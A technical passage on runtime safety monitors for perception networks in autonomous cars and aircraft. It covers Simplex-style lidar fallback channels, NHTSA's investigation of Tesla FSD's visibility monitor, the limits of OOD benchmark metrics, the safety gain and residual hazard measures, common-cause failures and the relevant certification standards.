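The proof also has a gap, because it covers the step that separates obstacles from the road but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. Those steps reduce false alarms, but a mistake in them could in principle discard a real obstacle. The Waymo test used the full algorithm, which gives some reassurance, but a test on 16 scenes is weaker evidence than a proof.

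### Synergistic Simplex: information in both directions

Perception Simplex is also very cautious. It has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane, and its only response to a missed obstacle is a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by passing information between the two channels.

One link between the channels lets the main channel try again. When the main channel proposes a plan that breaks a safety constraint, such as driving through a spot where the lidar has detected an obstacle, the safe channel sends back the constraint and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it satisfies the constraint and brakes otherwise.

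The safety theorem for this link states that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints, under three assumptions:

- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state where the safe channel has a safe action available, and each such action leads to another state of this kind.
- The safe channel is working within its limits, so for Perception Simplex there must be no dense fog, for example.

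In the proof, the car follows the first or second proposal only if the check has approved it, and otherwise takes the safe action, which is assumed to exist. But the proof covers only one fixed state, while a real car keeps moving as the main channel makes its new plan. A team would have to add the replanning time to the delay L, which lowers the safe speed.

The other link gives the safe channel the position of the lane boundaries, as output by the learned software. This link is more contentious because safety certification standards prohibit the safe channel from using the learned software's outputs. Knowing the lane boundaries lets the safe channel brake for missed obstacles in the car's own lane, only release the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignore the rest.

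To decide which learned outputs the safe channel may use, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. A function is acceptable if no path connects it with the obstacle network in either direction. They exclude functions that feed the obstacle network, because a single fault in one could cause errors in both channels. They also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle network's output, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

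A second theorem states that if the obstacle network fails but the lane detector is right, the design is as safe as Perception Simplex. If both fail, it is less safe. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to a dangerous action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safe channel. The probability of a dangerous action is then:

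| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 28% |
| No safe channel | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 55% |

Bansal and colleagues argue that neither design's guarantee covers this loss, because a car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a wrong lane boundary may do no harm by itself for a while but could lead the car to assign a parked lorry to the wrong lane. The car could then only release the accelerator where Perception Simplex would have braked.

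Their definition of independence is also loose. It rules out a path from lane detection to obstacle detection, but both may use the same camera images, so low sun could spoil both at once. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the sensors work correctly. They also keep the restriction to stationary obstacles.

They tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, on an empty road in clear daylight. The main channel was TransFuser++, a network that turns camera and lidar data directly into driving commands. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on a road without an obstacle and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

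| Design | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, next lane | Average time, completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane link raised route completion from one run in ten to seven in ten without causing a collision. This gain is large, but it comes from a single scenario, and the scoring exaggerates its practical value because a run ended as soon as the car came to a full stop, whereas a real car might wait and then continue. Neither design finished the route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane.

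TransFuser++ can't accept constraints, so the team tested the second-attempt link separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safe channel would brake. The nuPlan runs had no Perception Simplex baseline, and no test combined the two links.

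### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Many vehicles have no second channel. A car with only cameras can't run a lidar algorithm, and lidar loses much of its detection range in fog. When a monitor raises an alarm, such a vehicle can only slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Engineers call slowing down or stopping a minimal-risk manoeuvre when its purpose is to bring the vehicle to the safest state it can still reach.

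Sometimes the vehicle can improve the doubtful output first. Ferreira and colleagues describe filtering the image and using sensors to examine one area more closely, and they suggest falling back to a broader label. If a network can't distinguish a car from a truck, the system could use "vehicle", which is enough for keeping a distance. Such repairs work only when the system can roughly identify what is wrong, and many of the filters are themselves neural networks.

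Slowing down is the mildest response. For a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 50 metres to 15. It also gives the network more images of an object before the car reaches it. The drawback is that the car may then be slower than the traffic behind it, whose drivers may be dazzled by the same sun or surrounded by the same fog.

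Stopping increases that danger, and choosing where to stop also depends on perception. To pull over, the car has to find the hard shoulder and check that it is empty, possibly with the same network that the monitor has just rejected. Stopping in the lane needs less information, because the car can brake for a few seconds along a path it planned from the last trusted images. But it is then stationary in a live lane, which is more dangerous on a motorway than on a quiet street. A team might therefore choose a different manoeuvre for each type of road, and keep the system off roads where no manoeuvre is acceptable.

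A human driver can see and understand the scene without the network, and so comes closest to a complete second channel, but is slow to respond. The table uses the same braking and half-second delay as before, and adds three seconds for the driver to look up, grasp the situation and brake.

| Speed | Distance with automatic braking | Distance with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15 m | 45 m |
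| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 50 m | 110 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 105 m | 195 m |

If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a car with automatic braking can travel at about 22 metres a second and still stop in time, but one that relies on the driver can travel at only 12.6. Above 12.6 metres a second, an alarm that waits until the obstacle is visible comes too late for the driver. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself and alert the driver before an obstacle comes into view. Handover is suitable for conditions that worsen gradually and last for a while, but not for a single missed pedestrian.

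### Tesla's camera monitor

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a system of this kind, Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver must supervise it and act as the fallback. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a runtime monitor, software to detect when the cameras' view has degraded.

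NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. When it closed the evaluation in March 2026, it had identified nine incidents, including one death and one injury (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD's monitor either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's records. In each of these, the perception network failed as well as the monitor, as FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

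The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023. A Model Y using FSD struck a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, according to the Chinese news article *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026). Tesla has settled her family's lawsuit on undisclosed terms.

The preliminary evaluation covered an estimated 2.41 million vehicles. NHTSA then upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that precedes any attempt to require a recall, and IT之家 reports that it now covers about 3.2 million. The nine incidents are evidence of how such a monitor fails, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in poor visibility or how often the monitor worked. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

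On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Any team should be able to answer many of them about its own monitor. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise that visibility is poor after the obscurity first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off. It also asks for the alarm thresholds and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

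NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less of a nuisance, but a driver who has stopped watching the road is more likely to miss a real warning.

The agency also asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unnecessary braking on the same day, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. This suggests that some false slowdowns are acceptable if they help a system avoid missing obstacles, although unexpected slowing is much less drastic than a full stop on a motorway.

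Tesla says it has improved the system. It began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare. In its March summary, NHTSA wrote that it didn't know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars.

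Tesla's public statements go further. NHTSA lists 15 of them and asks whether each is accurate, including one by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise actively, but a driver who believes the broader claims is less likely to be ready in the few seconds after an alert.

The agency has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented these crashes. Adding the lidar channel from Perception Simplex wouldn't solve the whole problem either. The crashes involved glare, fog and airborne dust, and the channel's detection guarantee doesn't hold in fog or dust. The safe-speed formula would still help in those conditions by slowing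 the car as the lidar's range shrinks, without waiting for a driver to react.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no sign of a recall. NHTSA's description of the fault is still an allegation.

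## Testing the monitor and the whole system

NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Most research papers on monitors instead report one or two benchmark scores. These scores make methods easy to compare but don't reflect how often the network fails or what the vehicle does after an alarm.

### What the benchmark scores measure

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, and it can be computed without choosing a threshold. A deployed monitor uses a single threshold, but AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no team would use.

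The other common measure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95), fixes the threshold. In driving benchmarks, it is the share of normal pixels a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous ones. Papers on image classification often use FPR95 to mean the share of unfamiliar images a monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so the two figures aren't comparable.

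Suppose a monitor gives 90% of errors a higher score than every correct output, and the other 10% a lower score than every correct output. Its AUROC is 0.90. With a suitable threshold, it would catch 90% of errors with no false alarms. To catch 95%, it would have to flag every correct output too, so its false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 100%, and a team that looked only at this figure would reject a good monitor.

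Both measures also fail to reflect how rare bad inputs are. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses the STU lidar benchmark, whose 1,960 scans contain 193,879,969 points, only 87,499 of them on anomalous objects. A detector that caught 95% of the anomalous points and wrongly flagged 1% of the normal ones would flag about 83,000 anomalous points and 1.9 million normal ones, so only 4% of the flagged points would be anomalous. *ReinSeg* therefore mainly uses average precision, the share of flagged points that are anomalous, averaged over detection rates.

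The usual OOD benchmark for object detectors has a more basic gap. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that it checks only the boxes a detector produces, so it doesn't penalise a detector for missing an unknown object, such as the scooter.

A detector that scores well at OOD detection may also fail to catch errors on familiar inputs, such as mislabelled pedestrians. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. GRAM, a detector that compares correlations between features with those in the training data, separated OOD images from familiar ones with an average AUROC of about 0.90. It scored only 0.50, the same as guessing, at separating misclassified familiar images from correctly classified ones. Plain softmax confidence scored 0.85 on the same task.

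### Why rankings on image benchmarks change

OpenOOD is the most widely used collection of OOD tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, and newer benchmarks have extended these tests to medical and industrial images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) ran 23 detectors on all three kinds of image. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of them. The ImageNet column includes some images very unlike ImageNet's, such as handwritten digits, so its scores don't match the official OpenOOD ones.

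| Detector | ImageNet | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.966 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 0.899 | 0.841 | 0.961 |
| GRAM | 0.856 | 0.751 | 0.976 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.856 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers weighted using OOD images | 0.544 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.779 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Energy | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.673 |

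PRISM, the paper's own method, joins features from early and late layers into one vector before measuring distance. It had the best average result, using the same settings throughout, but on ImageNet it only matched the much simpler scaled Mahalanobis distance. The weighted Mahalanobis detector came first on medical images but did little better than guessing on ImageNet.

Such reversals happen partly because the most useful layers differ between tasks. When the team fitted the layer weights, early layers got the most weight on images of tissue samples, middle layers on endoscopy videos, and late layers on ImageNet. A detector that uses only the last hidden layer will therefore do well on some test sets and badly on others, however good its formula is.

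How well a detector works also depends on the network. In the January study of 56 networks, the kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank across those networks, but it came 18th of 23 on ImageNet in the same team's September comparison, which used a single ResNet-50 and a different selection of test images.

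Some published gains come from tuning the detector on the kind of data used to test it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on half the images from an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, which is common practice. When they tested on an OOD dataset the detectors had never seen, the AUROC of a linear detector on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A score with no tuning reached 0.808, so the fitting had taught the detector to recognise one dataset and made it worse at recognising new OOD data. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm.

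A team should test a vehicle's monitor on whole kinds of failure that it left out when fitting the monitor. For example, if the team used images of animals and fallen cargo for fitting, it should test the monitor on scooters rather than more animals.

### Standings on driving scenes

Benchmarks for driving scenes usually score every pixel. Segment Me If You Can has one track for unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. ISSU is newer and larger. The table gives average precision, then the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The ISSU figures are for its static images and detectors trained on Cityscapes. They come from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), and the first row comes from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

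| Detector | Segment Me, anomalies | Segment Me, obstacles | ISSU, anomalies | ISSU, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6%, 2.5% | 90.6%, 0.07% | – | – |
| UNO | 96.3%, 2.0% | 93.2%, 0.2% | 55.5%, 92.9% | 66.3%, 90.8% |
| SAFe | 95.9%, 4.1% | 95.5%, 0.04% | 32.1%, 16.9% | 93.8%, 1.7% |
| PixOOD | 68.9%, 54.3% | 88.9%, 0.3% | 11.4%, 73.7% | 92.3%, 5.1% |

The leading methods appear to have nearly solved Segment Me If You Can. But on ISSU, UNO has to flag almost the whole image to find 95% of the anomalous pixels. Its average precision there is still higher than SAFe's, which suggests that UNO ranks many anomalous pixels near the top and a minority near the bottom, like the monitor in the example above. Which of the two is better depends on whether the fallback can tolerate false alarms.

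UNO's collapse is partly due to its training data. When UNO was trained on ISSU's own street images, its false-alarm rate was only 3.0% on the static anomalies but stayed near 90% on the benchmark's temporal part.

The construction of a test set can favour one design over another. Mu and colleagues trained LARAD on street scenes into which they had copied bins and other roadside objects, to teach it that some objects don't belong on the road. Its false-alarm rate was 0.04% on Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are also pasted in, and 11.58% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where they are real. Mu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to very small obstacles. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that detectors can score well on pasted objects by noticing the pasting, which may also explain the difference. The paper also criticises the RoadAnomaly test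 set because its cameras sit at a different height and angle from those in Cityscapes.

Published figures can disagree even for the same method. Mu and colleagues report an average precision of 96.4% for PixOOD on RoadAnomaly, while Delić and colleagues report 66.4%. They cite different papers on PixOOD, so they may be describing different versions, although they report the same figures for it on Segment Me If You Can.

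An accurate method can also be too slow to use at runtime. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, so a vehicle that records ten images a second would record 77 more before SAFe finished processing the first.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A team that wants to know what a monitor does for its own system can count outcomes instead. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this. In the simplified version that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all n test images:

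safety gain = (wrong outputs the monitor rejects) / n

residual hazard = (wrong outputs the monitor accepts) / n

availability cost = (right outputs the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. If a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 30 of those and 100 that the network got right, the safety gain is 0.03, the residual hazard is 0.02 and the availability cost is 0.10.

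Unlike AUROC, these measures change with the network and the threshold, as they must for a safety argument. They also change with the mix of test images, so a test set with too little fog understates the residual hazard of a monitor that fails in fog. Counting images gives a slightly misplaced box the same weight as a missed pedestrian, and a hundred consecutive errors on one approach the same weight as a hundred errors scattered over a year.

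### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test their three monitors on the runway detector, separately and together. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained detector, for 20 passes over 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They used five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, with exactly one runway in each image.

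A predicted box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one with an intersection over union of at least 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked four image statistics, and the box monitor checked the detector's internal values for each predicted rectangle. The last two columns were calculated from the published figures.

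| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – |
| ODD rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| ODD rules, image statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 21% |
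| ODD rules, box monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% |
| Image statistics, box monitor | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

Together, the monitors almost halved the residual hazard. They caught about 215 of the 447 images with errors and rejected about 688 images with correct outputs. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains.

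The improvement looks smaller when compared with random rejection. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would leave a residual hazard of 0.202 × 0.592, or about 0.120, compared with 0.105 for the three monitors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. Only the box monitor did much better than chance. Of its alarms, 38% were real, compared with an error rate of 20% across all images.

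The ODD monitor should arguably be judged more leniently, because it is meant to reject images from outside the approach cone, whether or not the detector gets them right, and the test set deliberately includes such images. An aircraft that rarely leaves the cone would lose much less availability. This reasoning does not apply to the other two monitors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

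### The same monitors on corrupted images

The team then altered all 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths, and left the position data unchanged so that the ODD monitor could not react. The table shows the results at the highest strength.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image statistics: hazard, cost | Box monitor: hazard, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.000, 0.395 | 0.401, 0.098 |
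| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.000, 0.384 | 0.486, 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.012, 0.666 | 0.213, 0.090 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.407 | 0.124, 0.433 | 0.324, 0.104 |
| Noise | 0.816 | 0.000, 0.184 | 0.769, 0.085 |

The image-statistics monitor left far less hazard than the box monitor under every corruption. In three of the five rows it left none, but only because it rejected every image. Rejecting everything is sensible in heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of the images. In heavy fog, however, the monitor rejected 95% of the images even though the detector was still right on 71%. In effect, it turns the detector off in bad conditions more than it filters out individual errors.

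Under heavy noise, the box monitor rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that the noise made the detector miss the runway altogether, which left no rectangle for the monitor to check.

### What the monitors demand of the fallback

So far, a rejected image has counted as safe. In reality the fallback has to deal with it, and the fallback can fail too. Let q be the share of rejected images on which the fallback responds unsafely. Then

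total hazard = residual hazard + (safety gain + availability cost) × q

For all three monitors on the uncorrupted images, this is 0.105 + 0.408q. Without monitors the hazard is 0.202, so the monitors help only if

q < (0.202 − 0.105) / 0.408 ≈ 0.24

A fallback reduces errors only if it fails on a smaller share of the rejected images than the detector would have. The detector would have been wrong on 24% of them, which is the share of alarms that are real, so a fallback that fails on more than 24% adds errors.

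| Fallback error rate q | No monitor | Box monitor alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.202 | 0.162 | 0.105 |
| 5% | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| 30% | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.227 |

With a good fallback, all three monitors together are clearly best. Above a q of about 19%, the box monitor alone does better because it sends fewer images to the fallback. Even a perfect fallback can't bring the total below 0.105, because errors that the monitors accept never reach it. Going below that requires a better network or monitor.

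The team has to measure q on the images that the monitors reject. A fallback that fails on 5% of all images may fail on 30% of the rejected ones if they include most of the foggy images. The calculation also applies to a single image, and an aircraft takes many on each approach, so 0.105 is not the probability of a crash.

Simulation can show how a monitor's performance on images relates to accidents. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions. These tests include the effects of delays, repeated alarms and the fallback's own mistakes. They also describe a study of emergency drone landings in which researchers gave each possible landing zone a safety score to compare where the drone would land with each monitor. However, the results are limited by the quality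 of the simulated images, and the tests leave out scenarios that nobody thought of.

### Why the failure probabilities don't multiply

As with a camera and a lidar, a team can multiply the failure rates of a network and its fallback only if the two fail independently. In general,

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the network has failed)

and the second factor can be much larger than the fallback's average failure rate.

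Suppose 95% of driving is in clear weather and 5% in fog, and the network and the fallback each fail on 0.5% of images in clear weather and 20% in fog. In fog, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of images, which alone is 0.2% of all images. Each has an average failure rate of 1.475%, and multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of only 0.022%. This is about a ninth of the true rate, even though the failures are independent within each kind of weather. Safety engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures.

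Components can fail together because of something outside the vehicle, such as fog, or because they share a camera, power supply or clock. Less visibly, they may share training images, annotators or feature vectors, and a gap in any of these can affect several components at once. One way to look for such causes is to trace everything each component depends on, including its data, and mark whatever appears more than once. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists diversity of function, physical parts, design and data among the principles for making components independent.

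Tracing finds only the causes people can see, so a team should also run every component on the same labelled images and count joint failures. Published figures allow a rough check of the runway monitors, which separately missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the detector's errors. If the misses were independent, the combined residual hazard would be 0.202 × 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.100. The measured value was 0.105, so on this test set the monitors failed together only slightly more often than independent monitors would. The team should repeat the check for each kind of weather and location, because averages can hide a condition in which all the components fail together.

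The team can gather more evidence by deliberately introducing faults, such as smearing a lens, delaying a sensor or deleting an object, and seeing which components fail together. Fenn and colleagues recommend guide words for this kind of analysis: omission, commission, early, late and value. For a monitor, omission means a missing alarm, commission means a false alarm, and late means an alarm that arrives after the last point at which the car could brake in time.

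To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 100,000 leads to a joint failure, a team needs to test about 300,000 independent images and find no joint failures. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures that many images in just under three hours, but consecutive frames aren't independent, so the test requires far more driving.

### Assuring a monitor that was itself learned

Aviation engineers assign each component a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. In a common design, a simple monitor at level A checks a complex function at level C. Fenn and colleagues explain that this design works when the monitor can use easily verified technology, such as a check that a value lies in an allowed range. Range checks may not be enough to tell whether a neural network's output is safe, and a more capable monitor is harder to verify.

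In the runway results, the rules about position are simple enough to certify but were barely better than chance at finding errors. The box monitor was better on ordinary images, but it depends on internal values that engineers cannot interpret. A neural-network monitor is even harder to assure. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. According to one 2020 study, this had been done for an aviation system, but the developers withheld the details of their method.

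Putting the heaviest safety requirements on the fallback seems sounder. Fenn and colleagues discuss such a reversal, in which the learned function gets level C and the backup level A. This works only if something reliably detects when to switch, so the safety case must still cover the monitor. A design such as Perception Simplex reduces the difficulty because its verified lidar channel triggers braking independently.

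### Retraining the network

A monitor that uses a network's inner layers is specific to that network. Suppose a layer has two neurons and we swap them along with all their connections. The network's outputs stay the same, but every activation pattern 10 becomes 01, so a monitor that stored the old patterns would raise alarms on ordinary cars. Retraining from new random weights rearranges features much more thoroughly. In practice, the best detector for one of the 56 versions of ResNet-50 was often mediocre for another.

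After retraining the network, the team has to collect the features again, refit the monitor and reset its threshold. Rules about position and image statistics don't depend on the network's weights, but the team still has to remeasure their safety gain because the retrained network makes different mistakes.

Improving a network can make its monitor less effective. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) investigates this possibility. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 80. Retraining then removes 60 of the errors that the monitor caught. The monitor now catches 20 of the remaining 40, so its detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. The network makes 60% fewer errors, but the number the monitor misses is still 20.

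Vardal et al. (2024) describe a process in which retraining a model includes recreating its monitors and updating the safety case. *Transfer Assurance* notes that current practice requires a complete new assessment and safety case for each retrained model, and argues that the effort should be proportionate to the size of the change. This would make frequent updates practical, but it is hard to justify as long as small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects.

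### What regulators and standards ask for

The main text for aviation in Europe is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from 2024. It is non-binding guidance. Under it, applicants should monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD and outputs stay within their expected performance and confidence limits, and should record the results. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal provisions for trustworthy AI.

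SAE ARP6983 is meant to set out a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE and the European body EUROCAE have been writing it together, and it was still a draft in 2025. A team planning certification should check for a final version, since the requirements for monitors may have changed.

For cars, ISO 21448 has been a full international standard since 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a network was never trained on scooters. Schotschneider and colleagues use the standard as the basis for classifying the failures of perception networks. Manufacturers who follow it find the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk and keep watching for new ones after release. A runtime monitor is one way to do this.

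ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI components, along with ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in vehicle electronics. It covers safety measures during operation as well as training data and testing. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard and can change more quickly.

The two ISO documents and EASA's 2024 guidance set no minimum AUROC or maximum residual hazard for a perception monitor. The manufacturer has to derive these limits from its own hazard analysis and defend them to the assessor.
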